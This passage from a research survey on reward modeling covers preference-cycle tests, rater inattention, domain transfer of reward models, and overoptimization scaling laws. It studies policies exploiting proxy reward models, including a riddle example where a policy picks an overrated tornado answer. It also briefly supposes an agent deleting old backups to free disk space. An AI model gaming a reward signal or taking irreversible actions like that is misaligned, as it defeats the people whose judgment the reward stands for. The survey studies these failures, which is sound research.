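and likewise for every longer cycle. In one direction this is easy to see, since each $\ell_{AB}$ must equal $r_A - r_B$ and the scores cancel around the loop. In the other direction, we can give one response a score of zero and find the rest by adding up log-odds along any path to it. The condition guarantees that every path gives the same total.

If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores, so the choices pass, but uneven attention usually makes them fail. Xing's example has three responses, $A$, $B$ and $C$, worth 2, 1 and 0 by considered judgment. Suppose they answer a user who asks how a vaccine works. $A$ is accurate but dense, while $B$ and $C$ are in plain language, with $B$ mostly right and $C$ mostly wrong. Raters easily see that $B$ is better than $C$ but struggle to judge $A$ against either. The table uses Xing's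 numbers at a moderate scale and includes the Bradley–Terry fit when all three pairs are equally common.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Raters choosing the better response | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| $A$ over $C$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| $B$ over $C$ | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The sum around the cycle is $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$, so no scores fit exactly. The best fit is a compromise. With $C$ at zero and small log-odds of $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$ in the order of the table, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives approximately

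$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon,$$

and therefore $r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. At the scale in the table, where $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the exact scores are about 0.98 for $A$ and 1.11 for $B$. The reward model prefers $B$, although most raters correctly prefer $A$, and more data will make it more certain of this.

Response $A$ wins 60% of its comparisons, while $B$ wins 40% against $A$ and 88% against $C$, for an average of 64%. $B$ therefore has a higher average than $A$, even though it loses most of its comparisons with $A$. The cause is the same averaging that occurs when developers pool raters with different values, but here every rater can have the same values.

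This example is evidence against one way of fitting scores, not against learning from comparisons. A method that followed the majorities would put $A$ first, and the ordinary fit would too if the dataset contained twice as many comparisons of $A$ with $B$ as of each other pair. Defaults are a more serious problem because they can reverse the majorities, and then no method that uses only the choices can correct the error.

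The cycle test can also miss a consistent bias. If raters add a fixed bonus to every confident response, whatever they compare it with, the bonuses cancel around every loop and the choices pass the test. The reward model then learns value plus the confidence bonus. Passing the test shows only that some set of scores fits the choices, not that those scores measure value.

### Evidence from votes and response times

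Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured by weighted squares) was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. In simulations where true scores existed and the only cycles came from sampling noise, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached the observed figure.

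The effect is statistically detectable but tiny. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing's rough correction for noise lowers that to 0.0013. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakens the result ($p = 0.06$).

More importantly, the test gave one score to each language model, whereas a reward model scores each response. Xing notes that combining votes across prompts and raters can by itself create cycles. For example, three dice can be numbered so that each usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first, although every roll has a definite value. Similarly, language models could form a cycle even if a single score correctly ranked all their responses. To test reward models, researchers would need repeated votes on the same three or four responses to the same prompt.

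Xing's other study tests whether response times contain information that choices lack. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. Each extra step of difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 to 2.70, depending on the person, so people varied sixfold in how well they registered the same difference.

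A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much better it was. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

These results show that response times can add information to a label. Because the difference between the bars was always visible and only its size varied, the results don't show that response times can distinguish pairs with a small difference from pairs with a hidden one.

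### Preferences that do not exist

All the arguments so far assume that raters have a definite preference, even if their choices obscure it. Some philosophers and decision theorists deny this. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. Neither option seems better to him, yet they are not equal. If they were, a slight improvement to one would settle the matter, but the student could learn that he would contribute a little more to the war effort than he thought and still be torn.

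Options like these are incommensurable. They violate completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A single score assumes completeness, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. (A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and the student just doesn't know which.)

Preference datasets usually force raters to choose, even between options they can't rank. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a rater who cares about two things, say candor and kindness, but has no fixed way to trade one against the other. When forced to choose, the rater weighs them differently from one occasion to the next. The choices then look like those of someone with one value and a lot of noise, although the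 rater has made no mistake.

Suppose response $A$ is 3 points more candid than $B$, $B$ is 3 points kinder, and the rater's weight on candor varies around an average of one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The rater picks each response half the time. Now add 0.3 points of candor to $A$. The rater always prefers the improved version to the original, because it is more candid and equally kind, but prefers it to $B$ only about 59% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, if $A$ and $B$ are tied, anything that reliably beats $A$ must beat $B$ just as reliably.

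So incommensurable options also fail the cycle test, and a failed test doesn't show whether the cause is incommensurability, uneven attention or disagreement between raters. To identify incommensurability, an experimenter could repeat the improvement with the same raters and make sure they notice it. If they reliably prefer the improved $A$ to the original but remain split between the improved $A$ and $B$, even after the experimenter points out every difference, they probably have no ranking for the label to record.

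Benavoli and colleagues propose letting raters answer that two responses are incomparable, and they call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start" for not allowing this. They consider an assistant that can act or defer to a person. If the assistant treats forced choices as noise around a single known value, deferring is never its best option. When people can report incomparability, deferring to a rational person is no longer ruled out.

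A network could learn to predict the extra answer as easily as the others, so this would still be reward modeling by the definition used here. But the network would no longer produce a single score, and the developer would have to decide what the policy does when two responses are incomparable. That decision often hardly matters, as in Kangyu Wang's example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, where picking at random seems fine. It matters more for a medical assistant weighing a longer life against a more comfortable one, if training turns a 59% tendency into a rule.

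### From the theorems to real raters

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of behavior are known to be wrong in most applications, and examines how much error reward learning can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that eliminating ambiguity and error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Both papers study learning from behavior in general, but their warning applies to reward modeling, which also relies on a model of behavior. The warning rules out learning human values exactly, but the sufficiency claim only requires learning them well enough to optimize for.

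A theorem counts against that only if someone finds two accounts of what raters value that both fit the actual choices, are believable given everything else we know about people, and would lead a trained policy to behave in importantly different ways. Negated values don't qualify, because nobody believes people want the opposite of everything they pursue. A better example is raters who choose confident answers. They may like confidence or may be failing to notice errors, and a policy that optimizes for confidence will behave very differently from one that optimizes for correctness.

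Defenders of reward modeling have three replies, and each suggests an experiment.

**Pretrained knowledge supplies the assumptions.** A reward model starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of text about what people want and how they go wrong. In de Font-Reaulx's example of how such knowledge helps, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He might like anchovies, or he might mistakenly believe the can contains tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake. Similarly, a language model has probably already learned that people trust confident writing too much.

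This seems to be the best reply to the simplicity argument, because no developer chooses between explanations by program length alone. What people write about their own mistakes is itself human behavior, so strictly speaking the theorem still applies to it. But a developer can decide to trust that writing, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for.

However, reward-model training doesn't require the network to use this knowledge. A network that recognizes a mistake still lowers its loss by scoring the mistaken choice higher. Some of the knowledge may survive training, since the small reward model that Revel and colleagues studied still ordered 18% of pairs against their labels, and another language model usually agreed with its ordering. But a small model may also just have failed to learn those labels.

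A direct test would give raters a known blind spot, for example by denying them a search engine when they judge answers that contain fabricated citations. Researchers would train reward models of several sizes on these labels, then test them on pairs of answers where raters with a search engine reach the opposite verdict. The reply succeeds if larger models increasingly agree with the better-informed raters, against their own training labels, and fails if larger models and more labels only reproduce the blind spot more faithfully. Another version would mark which labels came from raters with a search engine. The model would train on both kinds of label in some subjects and only on labels from raters without a search engine in others, where it would then have to predict the better-informed verdict.

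**Richer signals restore identifiability.** Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other leaves open. Response times are a candidate source that is easy to collect. *ResponseRank* (2025) and several related papers build on evidence that people decide faster when their preferences are stronger. *ResponseRank* also cites findings that response times often correlate with the gap between the scores that a model trained only on choices gives to two options. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers methods that work for a broad class of decision models and notes that many experiments already record the necessary time stamps.

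Most of this work uses the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. If researchers ignore response times, the version in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, for example, raising the rate from 3 to 4 increases the choice probability only from 99.8% to nearly 100%, but shortens the average decision by a quarter.

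Hidden differences produce nearly even splits, where response times add little information. Raising the rate at which evidence builds up from 0 to 0.1 shortens the average decision by only about 0.3%. More fundamentally, if inattention slows this build-up, the rate is $\beta\Delta$, and both the choice and the response time depend on this product. A hidden flaw would then look like a near tie in the response times too. Xing recommends collecting response times to tell the two apart, but this would work only if inattention also affects them in some other way.

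Researchers could test whether response times or eye movements reveal when raters have missed a difference. They would collect pairs that split raters evenly. In half the pairs, the two responses would be paraphrases of each other. In the other half, one response would contain a planted error that experts consider decisive. If the signals are useful, they should differ between the two groups. The researchers should then point out the planted errors to new raters, whose votes should shift on those pairs and stay even on the paraphrases. Pointing out errors is probably more useful than any passive signal because it changes raters' attention instead of trying to infer it, which is one reason to give evaluators help.

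Observing a person's internal reasoning would in principle settle even harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and judge her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites but lead to the same call, and an observer who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which one she has. With a real brain, the observer would first need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. In practice, developers could ask raters to write down their reasons, although people may not know why they chose as they did.

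**People infer each other's values, so the theorem doesn't make value learning impossible.** Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. De Font-Reaulx's account, in which most values serve other values, is compatible with this conclusion because it already rests on a substantial assumption about how people plan.

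The fact that people understand one another therefore shows that workable assumptions exist. It doesn't show that a reward model has them, or that people's own assumptions are reliable for unfamiliar or difficult choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

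An experiment could compare reward models with people. Volunteers would make a set of choices, then learn all the relevant facts and mark the choices they now consider mistakes. Strangers from the volunteers' own culture and several reward models, knowing only the original choices and their circumstances, would try to predict which ones the volunteers marked. If the models do as well as the strangers, even for kinds of mistake absent from their training data, they have acquired the assumptions that people use. If they predict the original choices well but the marked mistakes badly, they have learned to predict the volunteers' behavior without learning what the volunteers want.

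Even a model that passed would leave a decision to the developer. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless. A perfect account of this person would include both their wish to smoke and the wish they would have if they knew the risks, and the developer would still have to decide which wish an assistant should serve.

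## Whether reward models transfer to new domains

Nobody can collect judgments about everything users will ask for, so every reward model has to score some responses unlike those in its training data. If it has learned the reasons behind people's preferences, many of those reasons should apply to new subjects, but if it has only learned what good answers tend to look like in a few domains, its accuracy should fall in others. Leike and colleagues considered this problem more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because developers can sometimes retrain a policy for new conditions if the reward model still works there.

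### The held-out-domain test

The experimenter trains a reward model on some domains and tests it on others that are less and less similar to them. Suppose the training data consist of advice on tenancy disputes. The experimenter first tests the model on reworded responses, then on translated ones, then on a different policy's responses to tenancy questions, and then on responses to questions about another subject, such as chemistry. The test furthest from the training data changes the kind of value at stake, for example by asking what a tenant owes a roommate who has lost her job, because a reward model can be very good at scoring useful advice without having learned anything about loyalty.

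Accuracy in the new domain is hard to interpret alone, since domains differ in difficulty and in how much raters disagree. The experimenter therefore trains a second reward model of the same size on comparisons from the target domain, tests both models on the same pairs, and records the gap

$$G(N) = A_{\text{target}}(N) - A_{\text{transfer}}(N),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $A$ is accuracy. Repeating this at several sizes gives a curve. Here are two invented ones, for reward models trained only on tenancy advice:

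| Parameters | Gap on chemistry answers | Gap on advice about family conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 points | 6 points |
| 8 billion | 10 points | 6 points |
| 64 billion | 5 points | 6 points |
| 512 billion | 2.5 points | 6 points |

At 8 billion parameters, the gap is smaller for family advice than for chemistry. But the chemistry gap halves with every eightfold increase in size, and the curves cross at about 37 billion parameters. Developers can expect the chemistry gap to become small in larger models, but nothing in the family advice curve suggests that size will help. An experiment on only the 8-billion-parameter models would therefore misidentify which domain is the bigger problem for scaling.

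Researchers should publish the accuracy of both the transferred reward model and the one trained on the target domain, as well as the gap between them, because the gap can widen even when transfer improves. If the transferred model improves from 60% to 70% while the other improves from 64% to 80%, the gap widens from 4 points to 10.

The test sets also need to be fairly large. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of pairs. With 200 test pairs, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, and the change in the gap from one model size to another has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a fall from 10 points to 5 could easily be noise. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 points.

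### Translation

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an existing reward model on pairs of summaries. They machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the three languages. Calibration error is the average difference between the probability the model gives to its choices and how often those choices are right.

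| Text to summarize | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

(The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from translation.)

Translating the original text had only a small effect on accuracy. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the original texts with random words, accuracy still fell less than they expected. A good summary has to match the text it summarizes, so a model that hardly needs the text is probably judging summaries mainly by how they read. If so, its stability when the original text changes would be a flaw rather than evidence of robustness.

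They also corrupted the summaries with more and more random word changes. The model's accuracy fell first, and its confidence fell to match only when the summaries were badly garbled. The model was therefore most overconfident on slightly unfamiliar text, which a policy will produce first as training moves it away from its starting point.

Leike and colleagues suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector based on the reward model's scores. Given one fully translated example and one English example, it identified the translated one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That this works at all is a little surprising, because the detector relies on the absolute level of the scores and Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between them.

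This experiment tested only one small reward model. It included no model trained on French, Spanish or German summaries, so it measured a fall in accuracy rather than the kind of gap defined above. Translation software may also blur the differences between two summaries, which would make even a perfect reward model somewhat less accurate.

### Paraphrases and two kinds of score

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing a reward score. Explicit reward models are the ordinary scalar kind, and implicit ones are policies that double as reward models, as in DPO. The team trained both kinds from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same comparisons and the same loss. One training set had 2,000 chat comparisons, and the other had 1,000 comparisons of math solutions.

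| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Those pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

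In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked those phrasings perfectly. On new phrasings, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Their explanation starts with how one training example changes the scores of other responses. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the network's internal states for the chosen and rejected responses. If training changes only the final layer, an explicit model's score for another response with internal state $h$ changes by an amount proportional to

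$$h\cdot(h^+ - h^-).$$

Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so when a reward model scores those states, training it to score the chosen response higher also raises the score of a paraphrase. An implicit score instead depends on the probability of the exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making "sure" more probable can make "certainly" less probable in the same place. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers and fixed internal states, training never changes the difference between the implicit scores of two words absent from the training data. For longer answers, training can lower the implicit score of a paraphrase of the chosen response, which would explain results worse than guessing.

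A rival explanation is that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The team tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognized valid routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

The explicit models learned from the same pairs, so the implicit models' failure on paraphrases comes from how they compute the score, not from a lack of information in the comparisons. Generative reward models that use the probability of the word "Yes" as their score behaved like the explicit ones. The result is therefore evidence against DPO-style scores, but not against reward modeling in general. Some of the explicit models' drop from 75.2% to 66.5% may not be error. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning, but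 people may have preferred some of the original responses for their wording.

### Other policies and other subjects

The same results give a rough estimate of the gap between subjects. Explicit models trained on mathematics averaged about 98% on the two mathematics tests. Those trained on chat averaged 62.1% on the same two tests plus one of code. If the chat-trained models did no worse than chance on code, they averaged at most about 68% on mathematics, at least 30 points below the models trained on it. Similar reasoning gives a gap of at least 16 points in the other direction, from mathematics to chat.

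These are large gaps, but the training sets were tiny, and averages over six networks can't show a trend with network size. WorldPM, by contrast, found easy transfer from a mathematics forum to chat preferences. The results may differ because training on pairs of right and wrong solutions teaches a network little besides correctness.

A reward model's transfer also depends on which policy wrote the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates changes in the prompts from changes in the responses, and Liu and colleagues report that implicit models in that study lost up to 7% accuracy when a different policy wrote the responses. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained three types of reward model on one policy's mathematics solutions, then used them to choose among solutions from two stronger policies. Those trained to score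 only complete solutions became less reliable on unfamiliar solutions. But with each of the three types, one of the stronger policies scored above the 66.2% it achieved with a single attempt per problem.

Reward models tend to transfer better to subjects closer to the ones they were trained on. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, learned from mathematics and transferred to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. They also conclude that generative reward models usually transfer better than scalar ones. In the comparisons they collected, generative models helped policies solve 3 to 9 percentage points more problems than scalar models did on unfamiliar tasks. But the advantage on familiar tasks was similar, about 2 to 8 points, so generative models may just be better at judging solutions in any domain.

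Better training examples can improve transfer without a larger network. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to write reasoning errors that the reward model would miss, while the reward model learned to catch them. Their model improved solvers' accuracy over the strongest existing process reward model by 3.4 points on average and by 5.3 points on out-of-distribution tasks. So a transfer gap that stays the same as reward models grow would not rule out progress from better data.

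*EST-PRM* (2026) shows why a single benchmark score is a poor guide to transfer, even within mathematics. It tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions altered in ways that should not affect their correctness. Two models were most sensitive to changes of position, and two others to extra steps. The model that was most accurate on unaltered solutions could do worse than the others on altered ones.

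### Large drops on competition mathematics

When discussing how poorly reward models generalize, Liu and colleagues also cite two drops in accuracy from *ThinkBench*. In that paper, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. They moved each problem to a new scenario and also made three noisy versions with typos or irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9% on problems from 1983 to 2023 and by 11.8% on problems from 2024.

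But these averages describe 16 language models solving problems, not reward models judging solutions. They also average relative declines, so weak solvers have a large influence. One model went from solving 1.2% of the older problems to 0.6%, which counts as a 50% fall. The scoring rule exaggerates the effect because half of the score comes from the worst result on the three noisy versions. A model with a 50% chance of solving each version, regardless of wording, would score about 31% instead of 50% if its successes were independent.

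In the study's one test of reward models, four process reward models each chose among 256 solutions from the same policy. Rewriting the older problems lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers by 5.4 to 8.2 points. Taking the policy's most common answer without a reward model also lost 6.0 points, so most of the fall came from the policy. The clearest sign of poor transfer was that the advantage of Skywork's reward model over the most common answer shrank from 5.8 points to 3.6.

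Huang and colleagues think accuracy fell more on the older problems because many models had been trained on them. Such leakage inflates accuracy on the original test, which makes transfer look worse than it is. It can also make transfer look better than it is if the training data included the supposedly new domain. The safest remedy is to write test pairs for both domains after the models have finished training.

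Whether a gap grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the measure. From the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion one, the relative decline on the older problems shrank from 34% to 25%. In percentage points, the decline grew from 4.5 to 10.6, because the larger model started from a higher score. Researchers who plot gaps against size should choose the measure before they see the results.

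### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also look for poor transfer by comparing reward models with one another, which requires no labels. Suppose every pair of responses has a right answer, and two models rank 30% of the pairs in opposite orders. At least one model is wrong about each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 15%.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

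All the rankings correlated positively, but they differed a lot. The top answers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to have similar rankings. The underlying language model had a small additional effect, so some of what a reward model rewards probably comes from pretraining rather than from people's comparisons.

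Much of this disagreement isn't error, because there is no right answer to whether love is greater than freedom. It is more worrying that both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, the models learned to penalize the words from offensive contexts and then penalized them where nothing offensive was present. Comparing the two models would not have revealed this mistake, because both make it.

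The models' scores also depended on how the question was framed. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the "worst" thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually. Some answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which response is better may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad responses.

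More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, this held for eight models on the "worst" question but only two on the "best" question. One-word answers are an odd test because reward models rarely have to score them. A code fragment ranked last also does no harm. The test is more useful for finding suspicious scores, which researchers can then check in full responses.

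### Missing skill and missing values

A reward model can fail in a new domain because it lacks the skill to judge the answers, even if it rewards the right things. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reward model scored multiplications of large random numbers, and its scores varied much more than on familiar data. This doesn't suggest that the model gives correct arithmetic too little weight. In their own tests of language models as judges, the models that solved more mathematics and coding problems were generally better at spotting wrong solutions, though GPT-4o was an exception. More capable language models may therefore improve transfer to technical subjects without any progress in learning values.

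An experimenter can test whether a reward model fails in a new domain only because it lacks knowledge by supplying that knowledge. Suppose a user who takes lithium asks about ibuprofen for a headache. One response says it is fine, and the other warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level and suggests calling a pharmacist. If the reward model prefers the reassuring response, the experimenter states the interaction as a fact in the prompt. If the model then prefers the warning, it only lacked the fact. Otherwise, it has a problem that medical knowledge won't fix. The experimenter should also give the same facts to the model trained on the target domain and recalculate the gap between the two models.

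This control is even more necessary for agentic tasks, in which a system takes actions rather than only writing an answer. A reward model may score an agent highly for deleting old backups to free disk space, either because it doesn't predict that someone will need them or because it gives too little weight to irreversible losses. Describing the consequences of each action to the model would show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which reward models fine-tuned on domain-specific data improved performance on held-out agent tasks, but an agent can finish a task without respecting the interests of the people it affects.

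In tests across cultures, the correct prediction may also change. If raters in one country prefer blunt feedback and raters in another prefer tact, a reward model trained in the first country will get many of the second country's choices wrong. These errors don't necessarily show that it failed to learn values, because its input didn't specify whose preferences to predict. The prompt should therefore state where the user lives and what the local customs are. Raters in both countries should also judge some cases where they share the same values and only the circumstances differ.

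For moral judgments, the experimenter could train on comparisons about honesty, privacy and keeping promises, then test on fairness toward people who aren't in the conversation. Each later run would hold out a different value, and the experimenter would repeat the test with networks of several sizes and a growing number of training domains. If the gap between trained and held-out values stayed at, say, 10 points up to the largest networks, regardless of how many other values the model had trained on and even with all the relevant facts in the prompt, that would count heavily against scaling. If the gap shrank toward zero without any labels for the held-out value, it would be hard to argue that the model had only memorized what raters like in familiar domains.

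## Whether larger reward models withstand optimization

Users bring a reward model unfamiliar questions by chance, whereas optimizing a policy against the model steers the policy toward responses that the model overrates. The optimization claim is that this doesn't make the policy worse by considered judgment. In controlled experiments, policies can be optimized further against larger reward models before their responses get worse. But those experiments use another network's score as the ground truth, so they don't show whether the trend holds for human judgment.

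### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A separate test of optimization would be unnecessary if accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted how good a policy a reward model can train. The table gives results for the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 selections |
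|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three like these, but trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

In the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so a reward model whose policy collapsed soon after its peak would look as good as one whose policy stayed there.

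*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checks it against human judgments of policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used DPO to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on each reward model's choices. Chatbot Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and a few untrained ones, without knowing which was which.

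The best of the nine reward models raised the policy's Arena rating from 1178 to 1216, enough to beat the original policy about 55% of the time. Four did not improve the policy. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, nearly tied for last, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced a higher-rated policy than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family (1204 against 1173). The reward models differ in training data as well as size, so this is weak evidence about scaling, but it shows that size alone is a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve a policy.

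Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than the other measures, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, which makes sense if policies exploit weak spots. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. DPO is also a weak test of whether a reward model withstands optimization, because the policy learns from a fixed set of choices and gets no feedback from the reward model on its new responses.

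Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested more combinations by using a reward model instead of people as the source of the true reward. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the rise in true reward when a policy optimized the proxy by the rise when a policy optimized the true reward directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

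In the simplest theory, accuracy would settle the outcome. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then a fixed share $s$ of any gain in the proxy's score is real, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

A reward model with 75% accuracy delivers half of the gain its scores predict, and one with 90% accuracy delivers about 90% of it. But Wen and colleagues found that, under heavy best-of-N selection, the true score hardly fell with some proxies and clearly declined with others of similar accuracy.

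They also found that some test pairs are more informative than others. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones, probably because the policy soon stops producing bad ones. A benchmark full of obviously bad responses tests a skill that matters mainly early in training. Accuracy can also understate progress, since the larger reward models of Dou and colleagues trained better policies without predicting preferences more accurately.

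### Optimizing against a known truth

Observing overoptimization directly requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout the process, and human raters are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human rater with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a design that most later work copies. They called this model's score the gold reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held out 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold reward.

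One example is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 of the policy's answers, which got a gold reward of 0.48. When given 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored this answer at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, but the tornado answer's gold reward was −0.34. When given 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which got a higher gold reward than the sponge. Results are this erratic on single prompts, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

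Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Each optimization method has its own values for both.

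Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1.25 ($\alpha^2/4\beta$) at a distance of $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, then falls back to zero at $d=5$. A better reward model with half the $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain, to 2.5, and the distance at which it occurs, to $d=5$. The divergence at the peak, $d^2$, quadruples from 6.25 to 25, so reaching the peak takes about 200 billion responses per prompt instead of about 1,400. No developer would sample that many, so overoptimization would no longer be a practical limit on best-of-N.

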